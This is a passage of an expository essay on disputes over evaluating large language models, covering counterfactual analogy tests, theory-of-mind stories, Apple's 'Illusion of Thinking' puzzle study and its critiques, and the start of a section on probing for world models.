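Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols. They tested three GPT models and 263 people recruited online. On the simplest problems, averaged over normal and altered alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with unfamiliar ones, especially those made of symbols. The hardest problems are less informative because people and models all did badly on them (26.0% for people and 19.5% for GPT-4).

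### Whether the models failed at counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models had failed at counting, not at analogy. They argued that solving a problem in a scrambled alphabet requires converting letters into their positions, and that language models often miscount. They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run programs. Without being told to, it used them to look up the letters' positions. It solved 40 of 60 problems with neighbouring letters and 30 of 60 with letters two places apart. People did about equally well, averaging 51.5% on the harder set, while GPT-4 without programs did significantly worse. GPT-4's scores with programs were nearly the same in a newly scrambled alphabet, so it had probably not memorised the published problems.

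GPT-4's mistakes give the counting explanation some support. When it had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter, it got nine out of ten problems wrong. It had used a program to measure the gap between letters only on the problem it got right.

The two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than their ability to count. The researchers told the version without programs to give only its answer, whereas the version with programs usually wrote out its working, which might have helped by itself. The programs also turned unfamiliar letter sequences into familiar number sequences. For example, b f z t and b f z n became 6 7 8 9 and 6 7 8 10, a pattern that must have appeared many times in GPT-4's training data. A sceptic can therefore say that the programs removed the unfamiliarity that the scrambled alphabet was meant to introduce.

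Lewis and Mitchell answered that counting is not part of the task. They said that solving the problem above only requires understanding what it means for one letter to follow another, without working out that p is the 21st letter. Mitchell had helped to develop letter-string problems with Douglas Hofstadter, and the two had said that arithmetic should play no part in them. That was the designers' intention, but GPT-4 may have approached the problem differently. If GPT-4 did fail because it miscounted, and counting is not part of analogy, then it failed for a reason irrelevant to analogy, as Webb and colleagues claimed.

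A check by Lewis and Mitchell is better evidence for their side. They gave GPT-4 the altered alphabets and asked which letter came after or before a given one. It named the next letter correctly every time, and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. So it could tell that n follows t and s follows c without counting, and if it still failed the problem, the cause must have been something other than counting. Noticing such relations unprompted is a large part of drawing an analogy, so the failure would still count against GPT-4 even if it could identify the next letter only when asked. The counting explanation is more plausible for letters two places apart, which the check did not cover.

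The need to count through an alphabet also can't explain the results on number grids, which have three rows and three columns, with a blank in the bottom right corner for the answer. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank elsewhere, people's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1% and GPT-4's fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, although GPT-4 could say where the blank was. When they replaced the digits with symbols, GPT-4 still scored 79.2%. It coped with unfamiliar symbols but not with an unfamiliar layout, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it could handle only familiar material.

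The human results also differ. Hodel and West's students did well on problems with letters two places apart, while Webb and colleagues' participants averaged 51.5% on the same problems. One possible reason is that Hodel and West showed their students an extra example that introduced the scrambled alphabet, whereas the example in the later study used the normal one. The two studies also recruited different kinds of people. A model that solves 60% of these problems would therefore be above human level in one study but below it in the other.

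Researchers could test the counting explanation more directly by printing each letter's position next to it in the question, and by letting GPT-4 write out its working with and without programs. If GPT-4 did much better with the positions printed, it probably had trouble finding them on its own. If it did just as well writing out its working without programs as with them, the written steps probably helped it more than the programs did.

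### What the newer models can and can't settle

By November 2026 the best models had no difficulty with these problems. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) gave each of five models 1,200 problems in a single scrambled alphabet.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
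| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

On the harder set, only GLM-5.3 fell below the earlier human figure of 51.5%. Some of the other models had specific weaknesses. For example, Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 3% of the sequences containing a wrong letter when the letters were two places apart. GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% on the easier set even at its lowest reasoning effort.

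These results refute the view that language models could never solve such problems, but they don't show why GPT-3 and GPT-4 failed. A later model that can both draw analogies and count will score 99% whether GPT-4 could draw analogies but not count, or could do neither. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to test GPT-4, or a model that fails as it did, and change one thing at a time. Lewis and Mitchell had in any case limited their claim to models that answer at once, and left reasoning models for later work.

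It is also unclear how GPT-5.4 succeeded. Long and colleagues used a problem set that was already public, so contamination is possible, and they don't report whether the models could run programs. They also warn against treating a high score on one alphabet as evidence of a general ability to reason. Still, a sceptic who accepted the scrambled alphabet as a fair test when GPT-3 failed it needs a better reason to reject it now than GPT-5.4's success.

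### The same question in different words

Some alterations are more like Pfungst's whispering because they make the question almost no harder. Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which of two stories was more analogous to a third. It chose correctly in all 18 cases when the right story came first, but in only 13 of 18 when it came second. People got 78% either way. GPT-4 was therefore relying partly on the order of the stories, which is irrelevant to the analogy. But its overall score of 86% was higher than people's, and 13 of 18 is better than guessing, so unlike Hans, it seems to have had some of the ability being tested.

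GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study led by Iman Mirzadeh of Apple, turned questions from the grade-school math benchmark GSM8K into templates whose names and numbers could vary. Models usually scored lower when the numbers changed. They did much worse when the researchers added an irrelevant remark, such as a note that five of the kiwis in a problem were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Changing the numbers is the cleaner test, provided the new numbers don't make the arithmetic harder. An irrelevant remark may mislead people too, since word problems seldom include information that doesn't matter.

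Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered the wording of a very simple task. A model reads a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and must say whether one person is in front of another. The reworded version changes some statements to the form "Bob is behind Amy". With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly, but it answered both the original and the reworded version correctly in only 56.8% of pairs. Shuffling the statements made little difference to the GPT models. Rewording all of them lowered GPT-4.1's score by a further 9 percentage points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by a further 11.

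Comparing results on each original question and its reworded version can reveal problems that are not visible in average scores. GPT-5-mini averaged 70.0% on the original questions and 72.0% on the reworded ones, but it got only one version right in about a third of the pairs.

GPT-5.4, at high reasoning effort, was nearly perfect on both versions up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the original version and 65.0% on the reworded one, where chance is 50%. Jiang and Zhai conclude that it lacks full competence, which they define as answering correctly for lists of every size and in every equivalent wording. This definition is demanding, since a person who read 2,047 statements would also make mistakes, and few people would infer that she didn't understand "behind". Length alone doesn't explain the gap between the two versions, because both have the same number of statements,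 but it may make the mixture of "behind" and "in front of" harder to handle. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model had followed the chain, because the questions always concern the people at the two ends of the line, and a model can answer them by finding a single statement about one of those people.

### Theory of mind and the transparent bag

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one story, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, Anne hides it under the couch, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) recount in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models similar tests and found that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children.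 He concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in the models or the tests did not measure it in people.

In one of the stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate, and several models got this right. In 2023 Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent plastic. Sam could now see the popcorn, but models that had solved the original still answered "chocolate". *ToMBench* (2024), a theory of mind benchmark, calls models that rely on accidental patterns in this way "Clever Hans".

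Ullman had called his alterations trivial, but a later experiment by Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse on such stories, though not as badly as the models. The review, which Ullman co-wrote, accepts that the altered stories may test more than the ability to track beliefs. A model might track beliefs quite well but fail to connect "transparent" with "can see inside". The wording can also mislead. If a story mentions that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, readers may wonder why the writer included this and decide that Sam must be relying on the label.

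Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from conflicting definitions. Having a theory of mind can mean giving the answers that people give, or arriving at them by the same mental steps. They compare this to multiplication, where a lookup table can give the right products without multiplying anything. In their view, most of the evidence that models have theory of mind concerns the models' answers, while most of the evidence against it concerns how the models reach them, so both sides could be right.

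That is true of some of the dispute but not of the transparent bag. People mostly say that Sam believes the bag contains popcorn, and the models said chocolate, so the models also failed to match people's answers. The two definitions give different verdicts only when a model's answers match people's across the altered stories too. Requiring the same mental steps is then more contentious, particularly as psychologists don't agree on which steps people use.

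### Reasoning models and the flower on the suitcase

Companies may have trained newer models on Ullman's published stories, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new ones on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. Claude got full marks on 10 of 14 questions with reasoning switched on and on 4 with it switched off. This comparison is more informative about why models fail than comparing an old model with a new one, because the same model answered the same questions both times. In one story, Jake puts toys into a box himself and then labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. They infer that the models already had most of the necessary ability and that reasoning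 made them use it more reliably.

There were two stories that no model fully solved. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu comes back and enters the room. The researchers expected the models to answer that he will look for the flower on the suitcase, since he can see it there. The models answered that he would look on the chest, and Claude classified the story in its reasoning as a "classic false belief task". In the other story, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium.

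De Haan and colleagues suggest that seeing what has changed requires picturing the scene, which people do without effort and models do not. But Claude's remark fits just as well with its having recognised a familiar story and given the usual answer. The models' success with a see-through shoebox doesn't decide between these explanations, because that story adds "so you can see what is inside". Adding a similar hint to the flower stories would help. If the models then succeeded, they could probably track Adu's beliefs before and had missed what he could see. If they still chose the chest, recognition of a familiar story would be the better explanation. The researchers should also test people. Some may choose the chest too, because the story says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away.

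### Predicting what others do and acting on it

Another way to alter a test is to ask for the same knowledge in a different form. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. Meta's Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but it played about as well as someone choosing moves at random. With a point for a win and a point off for a loss, it fell short of perfect play by 0.97 points a round. If it had played the best reply to its own predictions, it would have fallen short by 0.05. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the difference as a "knowing-doing gap".

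Psychologists assume that a person who can predict an opponent will use the prediction. The experiment shows that we can't assume the same of models, at least the fairly old ones in the study. It is less convincing as evidence about theory of mind. A simple program predicted 97.4% of the opponent's moves by counting earlier ones, and nobody would credit it with understanding other minds. Llama-2 70B may also not have been trying to win, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, since its developers trained this version only to continue text. The version they trained to follow instructions played slightly better, falling short by 0.86.

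Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent rather than whether they were right. In one set of stories, a person chooses between a nearby box of fruit and a basket about 50 steps away. In the other, a person at a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Each combination of beliefs and preferences about fruit has a counterpart about films, so if GPT-4o applied one theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, its predictions in the two sets should match closely. Within each set, its predictions agreed better with a model of human reasoning than with simpler rules, but the correlation between the sets was only 0.48. When GPT-4o had to infer desires from actions, the correlation was 0.18.

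This test allows for a theory of mind quite unlike a human one, so it avoids some of the disputes over definitions. But it assumes that the two sets of stories are equivalent. They have the same logical form, but waiting an extra 85 minutes is a greater nuisance than walking 50 steps, so a sensible person might predict different choices. The low correlation for desires is harder to explain this way. GPT-4o is also an older model, which the researchers tested in November 2024.

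### When blaming the test is fair

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers readily doubt a language model's successes but seldom consider that its failures might have causes other than a lack of ability. They call this neglect auxiliary oversight. It is one form of anthropocentric bias, which is holding models to human standards without good reason. Another form is denying that a model has an ability merely because it uses a different method from people. On their view, a model that had learnt a general method of addition would be able to add even if people don't use that method, while a model that relied on a giant table of sums would not. They would presumably object to a definition of theory of mind that requires human mental steps.

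Millière and Rathkopf's clearest example of an auxiliary demand comes from Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank's work on grammar. Researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can measure which one the model assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the second test, because the first also requires them to make explicit judgements about sentences. Millière and Rathkopf count this requirement as a demand because it lowers the score, and as auxiliary because explicitly judging sentences is different from being sensitive to grammar.

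Other failures come from giving people more help than models. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and practice but the models had not. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Limited computation can also cause failures, as when a model fails if it must answer at once but succeeds if it can write out its steps.

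Millière and Rathkopf apply this to the analogy dispute and find the counting explanation reasonable. They say that people must also count steps through a scrambled alphabet but can easily look back at it, so counting may be harder for a model. Their two conditions don't settle the matter, though, because showing that a demand can lower scores doesn't establish that it caused these particular failures. Everyone agrees that counting is different from analogy, but they still disagree about whether counting was the cause.

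A fair appeal to an auxiliary demand should therefore name the demand precisely enough that someone could remove it without changing the rest of the task. Lampinen's appeal meets this standard well, since he gave the models only the kind of help that people had already had. The counting explanation meets it less well. To their credit, Webb and colleagues named a specific difficulty and ran an experiment that could have proved them wrong, but their programs changed too much else about the task. The suggestion that models can't picture a flower on a suitcase is still only a possibility, because nobody has yet supplied the missing information and checked whether the answers improve.

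The appeal only protects a claim if its defenders would have found another excuse whatever happened. Suppose GPT-4 had still failed with programs, and they had blamed first the brackets around the letters and then, once somebody removed those, the spaces between the letters. Each excuse might be true, just as each of Le Verrier's unseen planets might have existed. But a defender who never says which result would count against the model's ability has stopped testing it. The same applies to a sceptic who proposes an altered question, sees the model solve it, and decides that the question was not altered enough.

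Some adults get the transparent-bag story wrong, but nobody concludes from this that adults lack a theory of mind. That isn't necessarily bias, since we have plenty of other evidence that adults can track what others believe, so it is reasonable to blame the story. With a language model, the other evidence is also in dispute, so anyone who blames the story has to show that it was at fault, for example by finding a version that requires the same inference about Sam's beliefs and that the model gets right.

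## Controlled puzzles: the dispute over Apple's "Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers who scramble an alphabet or rewrite a story can't tell exactly how much harder they have made the question. Puzzles of adjustable size give them more control, because they can add pieces one at a time without changing the rules. In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used four such puzzles to test reasoning models. The models solved the small versions but none of the large ones, and the researchers concluded that the models had not learned a general ability to solve problems. Critics replied within days that the tests were unfair.

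Of all the disputes over language models, this one is probably the most like the dispute over Weber's bars. The two sides largely agreed on what the models had written and argued about whether the tests were competent. But people could check several of their claims without first deciding whether the models can reason.

### What the models did

To move a stack in the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves every disc except the largest out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N discs take 2^N − 1 moves, or 255 for eight discs.

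In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends of a row by sliding or jumping into a single empty space, which takes 24 moves with four of each colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly to avoid contamination, which they suspected in results from annual mathematics exams. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which show their working, with counterparts that don't, and they also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of each puzzle. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, which are chunks of text, often a short word or part of one. A program checked each answer by playing through its moves, and a single illegal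 move made the whole answer wrong.

On the smallest puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium-sized ones the reasoning models were ahead, and on large ones both kinds scored zero or close to it. A score of zero in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%. The drop could be abrupt. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs less than 80% of the time and hardly ever solved it with eight. He found this embarrassing because Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with a computer program in 1957.

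Two other results surprised the researchers. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but wrote less near the size where they began to fail, even though they were well below their output limit. Including an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt also barely changed the size at which they failed.

### Room for the answer

One objection was that the models had reached their output token limit. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens.

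| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could have written out the answer for 13 discs or more, so failures at those sizes are not evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues left out puzzles with more than 12 discs when they revised their study. But the models were already failing at eight discs, where the answer takes up only 4% of the limit. Marcus makes the same point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, though he grants that the researchers should have dealt with the limit from the start.

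Lawsen's comment had at first seemed to explain the failures at eight discs too. Lawsen assumed that a model might rewrite the full list of moves every time it added one, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven discs. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. Lawsen then moved the calculation to an appendix and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have, adding that "the high-level conclusion remains unchanged". A regress keeps going when, as here, a new excuse for the failure replaces one that turned out to be wrong and the verdict on the models stays the same.

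The new explanation had some evidence behind it, since someone repeating the experiment had seen a model write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". If it were right, a model that stopped early should leave a list of moves that was correct but incomplete. Shojaee and colleagues instead found illegal moves early in the lists. With eight discs, the first one typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255, and with ten discs, around move 100 out of 1,023.

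Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, had a related explanation for why the models wrote less on large puzzles. In comments quoted by The Decoder, he said they were recognising their limits and looking for alternatives to writing out thousands of moves by hand, which he considers good judgement. This is plausible for ten discs or more, but less so for eight, where the answer has only 255 moves.

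Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection about space more directly. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached, and ran ten trials at each size from three to ten discs. The model never had to write the whole solution at once, but it still failed consistently from about eight discs. It also wrote less per request once the puzzle was too hard for it, which Chan's explanation doesn't predict. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse still. They seldom broke the rules, but they often moved discs back and forth without making progress.

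### Whether small slips add up

Even a model that has the correct method may make a mistake while writing a very long answer. If it gets each token right with probability p and never corrects itself, it gets all T tokens right with probability p^T. Lawsen gives the example of an answer with 10,000 tokens, about what ten discs require. A model that gets 99.99% of tokens right would finish without a mistake in 37% of its attempts, while one that gets 99.9% right would do so in fewer than 0.005%.

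Shojaee and colleagues replied to a version of this objection that blames random sampling. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, but at a setting called temperature zero they always choose the one they rate most likely. At this setting, DeepSeek-R1 stopped solving the Tower of Hanoi at eight discs. With random sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles and stopped at nine. So random sampling wasn't the main cause of the failures and may even have delayed them. The experiment doesn't rule out slips, though, because the token a model rates most likely can still be wrong.

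Claude's scores are more informative about slips. Suppose Claude was equally likely to slip at every move, whatever the size of the stack. If it solved seven discs (127 moves) 80% of the time, it should have solved eight discs (255 moves) with probability 0.8^(255/127), or 64% of the time. It hardly ever solved eight, so it must have slipped more often per move on the taller stack.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest how this could happen without any breakdown in reasoning. At each step, a language model has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter and disregard the rest. They suppose that it always does this slightly wrong, and that the errors add up over a long text until an incorrect token beats the correct one. The errors at different steps are then related to each other, and the simple formula p^T no longer applies. Raju and Netrapalli found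 that such a formula fitted their data badly, and derived another:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the length of the task, r is the noise rate per token, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The function γ(s, y) is the area under the curve t^(s−1)e^(−t) between 0 and y, and Γ(s) is the total area under it. Accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks, then drops as tasks get longer. If q is 4, for example, a model that solves 80% of puzzles with 127 moves would solve only 17% of those with 255.

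They tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, with about 200,000 prompts to two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted most of the results closely, but was off in some cases and failed completely in one. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves, so a good fit is only modest evidence for the mechanism. But the fit does show that accuracy can fall steeply even if the model never changes its method.

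The positions of the first errors are harder to reconcile with this explanation. If slips built up only with the length of the answer, a model that often got through 127 moves with seven discs should not usually go wrong around move 40 or 50 with eight. Similarly, Claude went wrong before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with ten. The model's working also adds to the text before each move, so longer working might explain some early errors. Otherwise the model must have been doing something different on the taller stacks, perhaps giving a hasty answer to a task it had rated as infeasible. Researchers could investigate this by having a model continue a correct list from move 40, with the same amount of preceding text for every stack size.

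### Six pairs in a boat for three

The most embarrassing objection for Apple concerned the River Crossing puzzle. The researchers had used a three-person boat for all puzzles with more than three pairs of actors and agents. Lawsen pointed out that with this boat, puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution. The models had therefore scored zero on impossible puzzles, and would have scored zero even if they had correctly said that no solution exists.

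When there are agents on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as their own agent, since otherwise they would be with somebody else's. Each bank therefore holds only complete pairs. The first time any agents cross, at most three can go, and then somebody has to bring the boat back. Unless all the agents return, the boat must carry exactly one complete pair, because it has no room for two pairs and any other load would separate a pair. This leaves at most two agents on the far bank. The next crossing can either take one pair over, which only restores the previous position, or take all the agents on the near bank at once. The boat holds three people, so there can be at most five pairs.

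Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs, describing them only as less suitable for testing planning because they need a larger boat. They also replied that most models had failed from three pairs upwards. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings, and the first mistake came as early as the fourth, so neither a lack of output space nor a long accumulation of errors can explain the failure.

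Apple's researchers suspect that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing than of the Tower of Hanoi, which would suggest that they rely heavily on familiar solutions. Lawsen argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas other puzzles require the solver to search among many possible moves. Both explanations fit the models' failure at River Crossing with three pairs. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the models unfamiliar puzzles that follow a simple rule and familiar ones that need a search.

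Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated River Crossing using only solvable cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it reliably, even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The researchers conclude that the original study's poor results came from testing impossible cases. That goes too far, because they used a different model. The models Apple tested had failed with three pairs, which is solvable. Gemini had little trouble with that case, so it was probably better at this puzzle.

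The 100-pair puzzle that Gemini solved is also easier than it sounds. Two pairs can cross in a boat for four, and one pair can bring it back. Repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings without separating a pair. Gemini had far more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Its success with 100 pairs does show that it could write nearly 200 correct moves in a row, so the length of the answer can't be the only reason it failed with eight discs.

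Lawsen found a smaller fault in Blocks World. Apple asked models for the shortest solution, which can be very hard to find, but its grading program accepted any solution. A model that followed the instructions was therefore attempting a harder task than the one Apple scored. The prompt in the revised study asks only for a sequence of moves.

Lawsen wrote the comment largely with Claude Opus and, according to The Decoder, later said it was a joke full of errors. The blogger Kellogg (2025) reproduces a post in which Lawsen says he meant it as "obvious satire". Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used this to ridicule people who were still citing the comment. But Kellogg also notes that the comment identified real problems with the study, including a puzzle with no solution. Readers can check the proof that the puzzle is unsolvable without trusting Lawsen or Claude.

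### Giving the model the recipe

Iman Mirzadeh, who led the Apple study with Parshin Shojaee, told Marcus that the argument was not simply that models have limits and people don't. He put more weight on the finding that giving models a procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help. Working out a solution should take much more effort than following one, so a model that fails equally at both seems unable to carry out logical steps.

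Critics replied that the models already knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, so giving them the recipe added nothing. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which they thought was less familiar, and again the recipe made little difference. But while the Tower of Hanoi recipe leads straight to the answer, the Checker Jumping recipe is to try every possible move and go back when stuck, so a model that followed it faithfully would still have to search through many dead ends. The Checker Jumping result therefore doesn't show that models fail when they only have to follow the steps of a solution.

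A better experiment would give the model a recipe that specifies the right move in each position. *LEAD* (2026) describes such prompts, which contain the best strategy for both puzzles. The prompts also require the model to write down the new position after every move, so researchers can tell whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tried to remove the need to keep track of the discs. They let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 move one disc at a time in a program that blocked illegal moves and displayed the new position after each legal one. If the models had failed only because they lost track, they should have done better. They did worse, and began to fail on smaller stacks than when they had to write out the whole solution. The models often returned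 to earlier positions and repeated the moves they had made there.

This is fairly good evidence that the models' failures are not caused by difficulty keeping track of the discs. However, Su and colleagues ran each test only once, and they used the ordinary versions of the models for the step-by-step test. They suggest that reasoning models might behave the same way, but did not test this.

### Newer models on larger puzzles

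In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. These included the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Checker Jumping, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models did well on small puzzles, but past a certain size their accuracy often fell by more than 50%. Longer working didn't reliably help. The sharp drops were therefore not limited to the models of early 2025, although companies have released much stronger models since this study.

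Its interpretation is more doubtful. Utsho and colleagues expect performance to decline gradually as puzzles grow if a model really reasons, and abruptly if it matches patterns. But they also observe that small errors can cause a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, because each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A solver who understood the puzzle perfectly but slipped on one move in 200 would succeed 86% of the time with five discs, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten. By their criterion, this solver might look like a pattern matcher.

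They also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest. Any curve that falls has such a point, so finding one doesn't show that accuracy has collapsed. Evidence for a collapse would have to come from the size of the drop, and even a large drop has several possible causes.

Marcus accepted in 2025 that larger models might do better, but complained that nobody could know in advance how large a model would have to be to solve a given puzzle. He also thought that a model that succeeds with six discs and fails with eight gives people a false impression of mastery. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on the answers, and it would be even if the models were reasoning but making mistakes.

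### Whether writing a program counts

A proof settled the objection about six pairs, and token counts and the positions of the first errors mostly settled the objection about space. The runs at temperature zero ruled out random sampling as the main cause. People can accept these results whatever they think about machine reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues changed their study in response to two of the criticisms. It is harder to settle whether the models should have been allowed to use a computer.

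Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. He reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give reliable figures. One of the four was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could almost never write out the moves for eight discs. Chan argues that a model that can explain the puzzle and write a program for it understands it in a practical sense, even if it works differently from a person. He also asks why anyone should judge a language model without the tools that products such as ChatGPT already include.

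Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools make AI systems more useful and raise their scores but don't improve their reasoning. Programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so producing one wouldn't show whether the model understands the problem. Like Marcus, they compare the model to a student who complains about doing integrals by hand in a mathematics exam because software could do them instantly. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method.

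The comparison works against a student who only presses a button, but less well against one who writes the software, since most teachers would take a correct program as good evidence that she understood integration. The models in Lawsen's test wrote their programs and didn't run them. Marcus answers that a model may simply be retrieving a program from the web. That may well be true of the Tower of Hanoi, but this allegation of contamination applies just as much to a model that writes out the moves correctly. If the solutions are as common in the training data as Shojaee and colleagues say, the puzzle was never a very good way to avoid contamination.

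Shojaee and colleagues also appeal to the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers are good, but he doesn't understand them. The researchers take this to show that someone can use tools well without understanding the problem. But the man is following rules step by step, which is very close to what they asked the models to do when they gave them the recipe. If Searle is right, a model that made all 255 moves without a mistake might not understand the puzzle either. So the thought experiment is no reason to prefer writing out moves to writing a program as a test of understanding.

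The two sides may be closer on this than they seem. Shojaee and colleagues say that tools become valuable when the model has to work out a program that isn't already known. Researchers could invent a puzzle with new rules, check that it has a solution, and ask models for a program that solves it at any size. Most arguments about tools don't lead to different predictions, but here a sceptic who attributes the Tower of Hanoi programs to memory should expect the models to fail, while Chan should expect at least some success.

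Suppose the models succeeded but still couldn't write out 255 moves by hand. Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as producing a sequence of valid steps from the start of a problem to its goal, so they would still count the models as failing to reason about large puzzles. Chan would say the models were reasoning and had sensibly left the tedious part to a computer. This part of the dispute is about what counts as reasoning. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suspect that the whole dispute may ultimately be about that, which is too sweeping, because people settled much of it by counting tokens and seats in a boat.

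Many people also make mistakes with eight discs, which is a problem for the stricter definition. Marcus acknowledges this as a weakness in the argument against the models. He replies that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, so an artificial general intelligence (a machine that can do most of what people can) should do better than a person. That is reasonable to ask of a machine that might run a power grid. But it concerns reliability, and people don't usually take losing their place at move 40 as evidence that they can't reason.

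## Evidence from inside the model: the dispute over world models

Arguments over what a list of 255 moves shows might end if people could see how the model produced it, and they partly can. A language model is a neural network, which turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of steps, called layers, until it reaches a probability for each possible next token. Researchers with a copy of the model can record all these numbers, known as its internal activity, and change any of them while the model runs.

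Researchers have two main tools for studying a model's internal activity. The first is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from that activity. To build one for tense, researchers would run thousands of sentences through a model, record the activity at one layer, label each sentence as past or present, and train the classifier on most of these records. If it then labels the remaining sentences correctly, the activity contains information about tense. But the model may not use that information, so researchers test this with the second tool, a causal intervention. They change the activity, for instance until the probe reads "past" instead of "present", and check whether the model's output changes to match.

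Many of these studies look for world models. A system has a world model if it contains a representation of how some domain is arranged and changes, and uses that representation to produce its outputs. A taxi driver who plans routes from a mental map has a world model of the city, while one who has only memorised a list of routes doesn't. Researchers have turned this rough definition into several tests, and a model can pass one and fail another.

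### The board inside Othello-GPT

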